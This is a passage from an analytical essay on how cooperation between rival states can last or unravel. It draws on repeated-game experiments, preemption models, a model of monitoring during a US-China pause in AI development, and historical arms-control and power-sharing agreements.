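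Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, found this result disturbing, because people in experiments usually cooperate for at least part of the game. They showed that a slight doubt about the rival can restore cooperation. Suppose A is an ordinary self-interested player, but B thinks there is a small chance that A can only play tit for tat. A then has reason to imitate tit for tat. If A defects after B has cooperated, B learns that A is an ordinary player, and both defect from then on. With many rounds left, A would lose more from this than it could gain from a single defection. B also does well to cooperate, since either kind of A will cooperate in return for the time being.

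The number of rounds in which anyone defects then has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. If we rescale the payoffs so that C is 1 and R is 0, Gan's T becomes 1.47 and his S becomes −0.27. Leaving aside any equilibrium that both sides could improve on, nobody defects while more than

1 + (2T − 4S + 2h)/h

rounds remain. This comes to 43 rounds if h is 10 percent and 403 if h is 1 percent. Kreps and colleagues note that the limits are loose, so defection may start much later. But a short agreement gets no guarantee from them at all.

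Cooperation can continue even if B knows that A is an ordinary player, as long as A is not sure that B knows. A keeps up the imitation, hoping to deceive B, and B pretends to be deceived because B profits too. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation also becomes possible with only a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds.

Other doubts do less to support cooperation. B might wonder whether A has stag hunt payoffs and so prefers mutual cooperation to a breakout. If only A's payoffs are in doubt, both sides still defect throughout. If each side has this doubt about the other, cooperation becomes possible, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

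The economist Roy Radner's explanation of cooperation doesn't require either side to have doubts about the other. Players are content to get close to the best payoff available, as *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) summarises his idea. If both sides plan to cooperate throughout, the most that either can gain by cheating is 0.7, by defecting in the last round. That averages 0.07 per round over ten rounds and 0.007 over a hundred. A side that ignored gains below 0.01 per round would keep the hundred-round agreement to the end but not the ten-round one. This explanation, like Friedman and Oprea's explanation of their results, works only when the stakes in each round are small.

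### How experience changes the date

Embrey and colleagues examined whether people learn to reason backwards. Students at New York University played 20 or 30 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new randomly chosen partner. Each game lasted either four or eight rounds, and the students knew which. The payoffs were scaled so that C was 1 and R was 0. On that scale, T was 2 and S was −1.42 in the easy version, and T was 3.5 and S was −2.83 in the difficult version.

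Earlier researchers had noticed that people cooperate more at the start of longer games, and many assumed that people struggle to reason back through so many rounds. But a longer game also makes cooperation more valuable, while a player who trusts a defector still loses only one round. The required confidence that the partner will cooperate until betrayed, used earlier for games with no fixed end, reflects both effects. In a game of H rounds, it is

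p = −S/(H − T − S).

| Payoffs | Rounds | Confidence required | First-round cooperation after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 85% | About 20% |
| Easy | 4 | 41% | Mostly 40 to 60% |
| Difficult | 8 | 39% | Mostly 40 to 60% |
| Easy | 8 | 19% | Close to 90% |

The two middle versions required similar confidence and produced similar cooperation, although one was twice as long as the other. The value of cooperating therefore seems to explain early cooperation better than the difficulty of reasoning backwards does.

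Cooperation still broke down from the end. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation rose with practice. But among pairs that got past the first round without a defection, the most common round for the first defection moved one round earlier for every ten games. The students were learning threshold strategies, Embrey and colleagues' term for cooperating until a chosen round or until the partner defects, whichever comes first, and defecting from then on. The best reply to a partner who will start defecting in round seven is to start in round six, and the best reply to that is to start in round five.

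Embrey and colleagues also reanalysed data on 340 people from five earlier experiments, some of which had seemed to show players defecting later with practice. Beginners often switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. As this switching faded, the average first defection came later, which hid the fact that cooperation was gradually breaking down further from the last round. In games of eight or more rounds, fewer than half of players' first games fitted a threshold strategy. By the last game, more than three-quarters did in all but one version.

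Players retreat from cooperation slowly where conditions favour it. Embrey and colleagues estimated how each student learned, then simulated 1,000 further games. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 percent even after long practice, although cooperation fell to 20 percent in the fourth round and 1 percent in the eighth. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent.

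Evidence is mixed for Kreps and colleagues' theory that players cooperate because their partner might be a committed cooperator. Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* tested the theory directly and found that it predicted behaviour well. But when Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative students from their simulations, cooperation unravelled only somewhat faster.

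### Endings when rivals can react at once

Practice has the opposite effect when players can respond almost immediately. In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) recruited 240 people in Bologna, mostly students. Each played 23 games, every time with a different partner, and could switch between cooperating and defecting about six times a second. Each second, players earned 1 each if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 and the cooperator lost 2. Some games lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds. Others could end at any moment but lasted 20 or 60 seconds on average.

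| Average length | Time spent cooperating, known ending | Time spent cooperating, random ending |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| 20 seconds | 63.3% | 52.3% |

In games with separate rounds, a random ending usually produces more cooperation, because players can't reason backward from a known last round. Here it made no difference in long games and reduced cooperation in short ones.

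When players knew when a game would end, cooperation collapsed shortly before the end, but it lasted longer as they gained practice. In the first six of the 60-second games, pairs that had been cooperating stopped for good an average of 17.7 seconds before the end. In the last five games, they stopped 7.1 seconds before it. In the 20-second games, the average fell from 7.4 to 3.8 seconds.

Bigoni and colleagues attribute the effect of random endings to what players learned from them. A cooperator typically took about a second and a half to answer a defection, and some random games ended before that. On average, a player who always defected against a conditional cooperator earned 0.48 per second in short random games, compared with 0.14 in short games with a known ending. Two cooperators earned 1. Defecting was still a poor strategy against cooperators, but players took longer to learn this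 with random endings.

In another version, players knew each game's length in advance, but the lengths varied exactly as they had in the short random games. Cooperation averaged 57.1 percent, between the averages for the two short versions in the table. After allowing for differences between the players, Bigoni and colleagues concluded that not knowing when a game would end reduced cooperation more than the variation in length did.

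An agreement's known end date is most dangerous when the parties are slow to respond to a defection, as governments are when they depend on inspectors. Their advisers can also work out the case for defecting early without having to learn it from experience.

### The race to move first

An agreement with no end date can still break down early if each side wants to move just before the other. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) gives the standard model. Two firms each choose when to adopt a new technology. Its price falls over time, so each firm would like to wait, but the first to adopt takes business from its rival. Once one firm has adopted, the other chooses the best time to follow.

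Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, sets out the profits on which the model depends. In an example that fits her conditions, each firm earns 2 a year before either adopts the technology. A firm that adopts alone earns 6 while its rival earns 1, and each earns 3 once both have adopted. The technology costs 80 at the start, and its price falls continuously at 10 percent a year. The firms discount future profits at the same rate. The second firm to adopt does best by waiting until about year 21, when the price has fallen to 10.

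The table shows what each choice is worth at the start, depending on when the first adoption happens.

| Year of first adoption | Adopting first | Following later | Both adopting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 11.1 | 15.2 | −3.4 |
| 6.9 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 5.0 |
| 10.0 | 20.1 | 17.6 | 12.9 |
| 13.9 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| 20.8 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

A firm that knew its rival would not adopt first would adopt in about year 14 and get 21.3. But its rival would then get only 18.8, and would do better to adopt slightly earlier and get nearly 21.3 itself. The first firm can foresee this and move earlier still. Each has a reason to undercut the other until the date reaches about year 7, when leading and following are worth the same. The leader's extra profit from then until the follower adopts is worth 18.75, which equals the extra cost of buying so early. Before year 7, a firm would rather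 let its rival go first.

Racing to be first therefore eliminates the whole gain from being first. Each firm ends up with 16.3, less than the 18.8 that a follower would have got if the leader had waited until year 14. Both would have been better off if neither had ever adopted, since their original profits were worth 20.

The result depends on the firms being unable to commit to a date. Hoppe contrasts it with an earlier model by Jennifer Reinganum, in which the firms fix their dates in advance and cannot change them. In that model, one firm adopts in year 14 and the other in year 21, and the leader keeps its advantage. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, checked whether the race arose because firms could act at any instant. He found that if firms can act only at set dates, the one equilibrium in which both use the same strategy approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's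 result as those dates get closer together. Each firm is then equally likely to go first.

Adopting first in the model corresponds to breaking out of joint control. This suggests that the first defection may come long before the best date for a defector, because a side that waited that long would expect its rival to defect first. The more decisive the advantage of going first, the sooner the first defection comes. If the first adopter in the example could shut its rival out permanently, the first adoption would come after 4.7 years and each firm would get only 13.8.

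Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from moving first is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms wait and adopt together late. Suppose a firm that adopts alone earns 4.5 a year instead of 6. Leading is then worth at most 20.1, while adopting together in about year 28 is worth 20.3 to each, so neither gains by adopting first. The early race is also still an equilibrium. Steg found other equilibria in which the firms plan to adopt together at a late date, but at every moment before then each faces a small risk that the other will adopt early. An agreement could therefore look stable for years and still break down before its planned end.

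### A clock that runs during a pause

In the preemption game, both firms can see what they lose by waiting. But a pause in AI development could become harder to sustain without any visible change. Gan calls this the agreement clock.

He assumes that the lagging country starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed development at the start of the pause while the leader stood still, it would need 12 months to catch up. Catching up would take longer than six months because 81 percent of the country's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source shrinks as the gap closes.

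During the pause, computing power doubles every six months. Research speed rises only with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. The later a secret programme starts, the faster its research and the less time it needs to catch up with the leader. If the leader can restart instantly, that catch-up time is how long it has to respond.

As the window shrinks, inspectors have to find secret programmes faster to deter them. The two sides will pay for at most 0.056 findings per month, as explained earlier, and this is enough only while the window is at least

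0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

Gan calls this the critical window. The next table shows how the agreement approaches it.

| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

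The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but paying them would leave each side with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

A constant gap between the two countries' AI systems is therefore a poor guide to safety. At month 24 the lagging country is as far behind as it was at the start, but the leader has less than half as long to respond as it did then. This differs from Powell's account of shifting power, in which the balance of strength itself moves. A fixed deadline for inspectors can also mislead. Suppose the rivals agree that inspectors must find any breach within a year, which is just soon enough at the start. If a secret programme begins at month 12 and inspectors find it ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the lagging country overtook the leader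 more than a month before the discovery.

### What moves the date

Cooperation ends later when monitoring is cheaper and earlier when the response is slower. The table shows the effect of changing one feature of Gan's example at a time.

| Change | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
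| The leader needs one month to restart | Month 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research, under inspection | Month 25.5 |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself less dangerous. Gan simulates a 36-month pause and finds that this commitment cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10 percent risk in his payoffs raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting and both sides will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

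Cooperation ends sooner between rivals that are more alike. A lagging country that relies less on the leader's ideas does not slow down as it catches up. If ideas from the leader supply 41 percent of its initial progress instead of 81 percent, at the start it needs only 7.6 months to catch up, and cooperation ends at month 2.5. If it has as much computing power as the leader and needs none of the leader's ideas, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, so an agreement never starts at the original price, though one could at half that price.

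If the two countries are level, a secret programme puts the cheater ahead immediately. The question is then how large a lead is decisive. Suppose it is the progress that a country could make in the first 12 months at full speed. After d months of the pause, a secret programme would need

12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months

to gain that lead. This is 12 months at the start, 7.0 after one year and 3.9 after two. Cooperation ends at month 12.4. If six months of progress is decisive, it never starts.

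These dates follow from inputs Gan chose and are not forecasts. They are very sensitive to the assumed risk of catastrophe. In the scenario he simulates, that risk is 80 percent if the rivals race from the start, twice the figure behind his main payoffs, and cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the risk is 28 percent, cooperation ends at month 0.1, because avoiding a race is worth less.

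He also assumes that being overtaken is decisive in itself. In his simulation, a lagging country that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader. But if the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months, it still reaches the level of top human experts first, at month 39.6. Overtaking the leader would then matter only if the cheater could exploit its temporary lead.

The claim that the window shrinks is better supported than any particular date, because the window shrinks whenever computing power for research keeps growing during a pause. A ban on new data centres, like the one Davidson proposed, would largely prevent this, although secret improvements in software could still shorten the window. Plan A would let computing power grow during a five-year pause, so it would need cheaper monitoring, a faster response or some other safeguard to last beyond the time limit in Gan's example.

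### When a scheduled end helps

An end date can lead the parties to reason backward from it, but it can also protect the leader. The leader stays paused until it responds to an alarm or the pause ends, whichever comes first. If the pause ends before a secret programme could catch up, the leader restarts in time even if inspectors find nothing.

In Gan's 36-month pause, this protection begins at month 31.8, when the remaining 4.2 months equal the catch-up time. With monitoring at half the original price, deterrence lasts until then. At the original price, deterrence fails at month 18.9, leaving almost 13 months without either safeguard. Ending the pause by about month 25.8 would close this gap, because no more than 6.89 months would remain when deterrence failed, too little time for the lagging country to catch up. The rivals could then review the evidence and negotiate another pause on new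 terms.

Each side still has a reason to restart before the end date. A trailing country that secretly resumed a few months early could narrow the gap, though not overtake the leader, and the leader could use the same months to extend its lead. Gan analyses each review date separately and does not work out the payoffs from such a head start. If each side expected the other to take one, both might restart before the agreed date, just as the New York students learned to defect one round sooner.

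## What treaties over weapons and joint management of technology show

Governments have tried for more than a century to restrain or share dangerous technologies, but they have mostly armed without agreed limits. In 2016 they spent about 2.7 trillion dollars on their armed forces, or 2.2 percent of world output. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) examines why rivals seldom agree to save some of that money.

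Coe and Vaynman consider the usual answer, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state can prove it is not arming by admitting its rival's inspectors. But inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it.

### When inspection helps an attacker

In their model, side A monitors and side B might arm. Each period runs as follows:

1. A either offers B terms or takes a costly step against it, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own. The costly step ends the game.
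2. B opens itself to inspection or stays closed, then accepts or rejects the terms. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to arm. Arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ (lambda).
4. If B tried to arm and failed, A finds out with probability τ (tau), which is higher when B is open. If B succeeded, everyone knows at once.

B keeps the agreement only if

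δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

Here S is what both sides together save by avoiding conflict, not the exposed payoff. W is what B can get once armed, and V is what B gets if A catches and punishes it. The left side is the reward B would lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered. The right side is B's temptation to cheat.

Inspection must also be safe for B. If A learns too much, it does better to attack than to keep the agreement.

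Suppose the disputed benefits are worth 10 over time and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Without an agreement the rivals fight or race, which leaves A with 6 and B with 2.5, so an agreement saves 1.5. An attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 0.1 and has a 20 percent chance of success, after which B can obtain 7. B then complies if A would detect a failed attempt at least 41 percent of the time. A's spies alone would detect one only 10 percent of the time, so B has to admit inspectors. The table shows what happens if the inspectors' findings also help A in a conflict, at B's expense.

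| A's gain in a conflict for every extra 10 points of detection | Least detection that deters B | Most detection that is safe for B | Can they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | No limit | Yes |
| 0.1 | 47% | 81% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 56% | 46% | No |
| 0.3 | 71% | 34% | No |

In the last two rows, no level of inspection both deters B and keeps it safe.

As the first row shows, the rivals can always agree if inspection reveals nothing of military use, however large the temptation to cheat. With perfect inspection, B could arm no faster than it would have without an agreement, and A would respond no more slowly. Gan's countries could find deterrence too expensive, whereas Coe and Vaynman treat the cost of inspectors as negligible compared with the cost of arming.

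Coe and Vaynman's main model lets only B arm, so A gives up no weapons of its own. They show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can arm. But a state that has let its programme lapse under an agreement may respond more slowly than it would have without one, and then even perfect inspection might not protect it.

### How well the theory fits

The theory predicts that rivals will limit weapons without inspectors if spying is good enough to detect violations, and that they will accept inspectors if the inspectors learn little beyond whether the limits are being kept. Otherwise, it predicts that they will not agree.

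Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War fits the last prediction. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. It mostly obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the Special Security Office, the agency that had concealed the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

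Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces because its military stocks had run so low that inspections would have revealed to France how little a British promise of protection was worth.

Cold War arms control is a closer comparison. A proposed freeze on strategic weapons failed in 1964, while the similar SALT I talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which could count missile silos by 1972. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered mobile missiles, which satellites could lose track of. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept the same terms themselves. The final terms included a sensor at a missile plant to detect banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

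These cases come from arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the arms races the inspection problem caused. The evidence is mainly what officials wrote about their reasons. It is persuasive for Iraq and Britain but weaker for the INF Treaty, because leaders who wanted an agreement for other reasons may have convinced themselves that inspection was safe.

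The INF Treaty also shows that agreeing on inspections does not settle how a party will respond to a breach. Its inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, a rival that broke an agreement could expect a long delay before any response, even if inspectors had found the breach.

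### The atomic plan of 1946

In March 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), written by five consultants to the US State Department, proposed handing the dangerous parts of the technology to an international authority. Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the two officials who led the work.

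The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report doubted that inspectors could police national atomic industries, since the same plants could serve peaceful and military purposes. It therefore proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material. Any uranium mine outside the authority's control would be a breach, whatever its owner intended.

A government could still seize the plants on its own soil. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations to keep a "strategic balance". A seizure would openly signal warlike intent, and the other powers could respond by taking over the plants on their own territory. The defector would then get roughly the race payoff instead of the breakout payoff. Plan A's foreign data centres would instead put each side's assets within its rival's reach.

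Spreading plants evenly among countries could not remove every advantage. The United States would still have had people who knew how to build a bomb, and a state with a hidden plant would have had more than its share of material. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also recognised that passing on American knowledge could speed up a rival's effort, so it proposed that the United States release that knowledge in stages.

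The order of those stages became the main dispute. Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946, with punishments that no state could veto. Under it, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and then discuss control.

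Both proposed sequences left one side exposed during the transition. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while only the United States had the bomb, and a survey of Soviet uranium could also have revealed targets. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed with no way to detect a secret Soviet programme.

The Soviet Union already had a nuclear programme. Its physicists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946, days before the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect. American aircraft picked up traces of the first Soviet bomb test within days of the explosion in August 1949, but American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date for a first test. The United States could respond by building more bombs, but it could not restore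 its monopoly.

No government tried balanced siting, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it would have worked. The failure also does not show that fear of a first defection prevented agreement, because Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945 and may have wanted a bomb on any terms. If so, the rivals were in what Oye calls deadlock, and a better sequence of steps would not have helped.

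### Battleships and the time to respond

The naval powers had an agreement with neither a common owner nor inspectors. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It stopped nearly all battleship construction for ten years and limited new ships to 35,000 tons. A 1930 treaty signed in London extended the pause and also limited smaller warships.

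Any of the five powers could have started an extra battleship, but it could hardly have kept the ship secret, because battleships were huge, took years to build and usually stood in the open during construction. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty's view that it would soon hear of a new one "from one source or another." A rival would then have had time to build its own. The powers made no agreement on soldiers or aircraft, which were much harder to limit because a state could call up civilians and convert its civil aircraft industry.

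Spies were less likely to notice that a ship was slightly too heavy. Japan and Italy built cruisers well above the 10,000-ton limit. In 1936 a British dockyard at Gibraltar discovered the excess while repairing one of them, the Italian *Gorizia*, but the discovery had no serious consequence. In the laboratory, players cooperated less when they could choose how much to defect, but the naval powers tolerated small breaches because an extra thousand tons of armour could not decide a war.

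Japan did not break the battleship limits in secret. It withdrew openly, as the treaty allowed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1934 | Japan gives two years' notice that it will leave the Washington treaty |
| December 1936 | The treaty's limits end |
| October 1937 | The United States starts building the battleship *North Carolina* |
| November 1937 | Japan starts building the battleship *Yamato* |
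| April 1941 | *North Carolina* enters service |
| December 1941 | *Yamato* enters service |

Japan concealed the size of the *Yamato*, which was almost twice the old limit, but the ship did not enter service until seven years after Japan gave notice that it was leaving the treaties. In that time the United States rebuilt its own programme, and in 1940 it ordered its fleet expanded by about 70 percent. Judged by the response window, the treaties worked well, because leaving them gave Japan no lasting lead in ships.

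The American response gave Japan a reason to attack early. Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of American strength in late 1941 to about 30 percent by 1944, which put Japan in the position of Powell's declining state. Japan had other reasons to attack in December 1941, above all the American oil embargo, but the expected decline made waiting less attractive. Time to respond protects a state from being overtaken, but not from being attacked before its response is complete.

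The treaties restrained spending on large warships for more than a decade. Competition continued in other weapons, including cruisers, whose numbers the 1922 treaty did not limit.

### A secret programme under a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it had no inspectors. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

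Laboratories and fermentation plants are much easier to hide than battleships, and they also make vaccines and medicines. The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network that developed biological weapons, before the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a breach, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Firm evidence came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

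The leak came 49 months after the convention took effect, and the defection came 175 months after it did. If discoveries came at a constant rate of one every 49 months, the chance of discovering a programme within 12 months would be 22 percent. At one every 175 months, it would be 7 percent. Gan's example required 32 percent. A single case cannot establish a rate, but this one shows that a very large programme can last far longer than the response windows in his model. An accident and a defector exposed the programme, and neither was part of a monitoring plan.

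The United States could have answered the Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention by restarting its own biological weapons programme, which President Nixon had ended in 1969. It had little reason to, because it still had nuclear weapons. The convention survived an enormous breach partly because the breach did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. An agreement over a technology that could give one side permanent control would not have that protection.

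The convention is hard to reconcile with Coe and Vaynman's theory, which predicts no agreement where spying is inadequate and nobody accepts inspectors. They could reply that the Soviet Union and its rivals never had a deal, because in their model a deal exists only if neither side arms. But that would make a signed treaty weak evidence of a deal as they define it.

Later talks fit the theory better. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections, arguing that they would put commercial and biodefence secrets at risk and still fail to catch a determined cheater.

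### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil have kept up mutual inspections of their nuclear programs. Both had military governments for much of the 1970s and 1980s, and during those decades both secretly developed plants to enrich uranium, which can be used in reactors or bombs. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each worried about the other's intentions.

In 1991, Brazil and Argentina founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), under which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Another agreement that year added inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who work for neither country.

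Either state could hide material or build a secret plant. The inspectors measure stocks and compare them with the operators' records, so diversion from a declared plant is hard to conceal, but a secret plant is harder to detect. If one state broke the agreement, the other could resume its own work and seek international pressure on the defector. It would not immediately suffer a decisive loss, because the defector would need time to enrich enough uranium and build a weapon. The arrangement has lasted 35 years without a known breakout.

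However, the rivalry had eased long before ABACC existed. Argentina and Brazil settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979 and agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy in 1980. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. Each told the other about its enrichment plant before announcing it publicly, and the presidents visited each other's plants in 1987 and 1988. By 1991, both governments already wanted restraint, and inspectors were confirming that they practiced it.

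When governments change, ABACC's inspections can still preserve the mutual confidence that a stag hunt requires. But their record is not evidence that mutual inspection would restrain rivals who still saw a large gain in breaking out.

Even these friendly neighbours had secrets to protect. In 2004 Brazil put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to hide their design. After a dispute, Brazil and the IAEA agreed on a way to check the uranium without fully seeing the machines. Like the INF Treaty's sensor, this let inspectors measure what the agreement covered while hiding the rest.

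### Why surviving agreements can mislead

Governments tend to sign agreements where they expect them to hold, so the survival of existing agreements overstates what the same terms would achieve elsewhere. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) therefore treats why adversaries negotiate at all as a question that comes before how to enforce what they sign.

Suppose there are 100 pairs of rivals. In 20 pairs the temptation to defect is small, and an agreement would last in 90 percent of cases. In the other 80 the temptation is large, and the same agreement would last in 20 percent. If only the first 20 pairs sign, an observer sees a success rate of 90 percent, but the rate would be 34 percent if all 100 signed.

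The choice of terms can also make inspection look less effective than it is. Rivals who distrust each other most demand the strictest inspection, so strict agreements may fail often even if inspection helps. Comparing inspected agreements with uninspected ones cannot separate the effect of inspection from that of distrust. Comparing the same rivals before and after one condition changed, as Coe and Vaynman do with satellites and SALT I, is more informative, although other conditions usually change too.

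### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for on-site inspections. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits.

The parties had known the final date for five years. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts that some experts had wanted a shorter extension in 2021, conditional on Russia negotiating in good faith over weapons the treaty did not cover. The Biden administration instead agreed to an unconditional five-year extension.

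Vladimir Putin offered to keep respecting New START's main limits while negotiators worked on a replacement. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Donald Trump turned this down, and his administration called for a new kind of agreement that would include China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months ran out, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described the two countries as having no arms control dialogue. In December, there were still no negotiations on limits.

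New START therefore ended because the parties did not replace it, rather than through a first defection.

Adding a third power makes a replacement harder to agree on. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept limits because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. Trump said that when he asked China to stop building, China asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. In 1946, the side that was behind also wanted the side that was ahead to disarm first.

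The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual condition that Russia and the United States first make deep cuts, which may be a sign of movement.

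### The first American-Chinese arrangements on AI

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. In September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two governments to warn each other of AI incidents. He kept export controls on chips out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

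After a summit later that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. By mid-November, there was still no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

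Neither arrangement requires either country to limit what it builds, so there is no limit for a defector to break. A working channel could still help a later agreement by letting a government ask about a suspicious event before it responds. The talks could also run into the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who value the talks partly for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities, which gives China a reason to reveal less.

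In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI, Bessent told CNBC. Satellites could not verify such a promise, and inspectors would need access to some of either country's most secret systems. That same week, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the presidents' next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, was expected to deal with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

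## What power sharing after civil wars shows

Unlike states that sign an arms treaty, which keep their armies, factions that end a civil war by agreement usually have to disband or merge theirs. More than a hundred such settlements since the 1970s are the largest body of evidence on armed rivals who agree to share control.

### Why disarming is the dangerous step

Only 20 percent of civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 percent of wars between states. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, rejects the explanation that civil wars rarely settled because the factions had nothing to agree on. The factions held formal talks in 17 of the 41 civil wars she studied, and in 16 of those they drafted at least a ceasefire.

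Walter argues that talks fail because a settlement requires each side to disarm. A state that is cheated can fall back on its army, but a faction that has handed over its weapons cannot. The exposed payoff (S) may therefore be far worse than continued fighting in a civil war. Disarming in small steps only postpones the moment when a side can no longer defend itself, and its rival can wait until then to attack. Robert Mugabe, who led rebels in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), said he would rather give his opponents every seat in parliament and keep the army than win a majority and leave the army to them.

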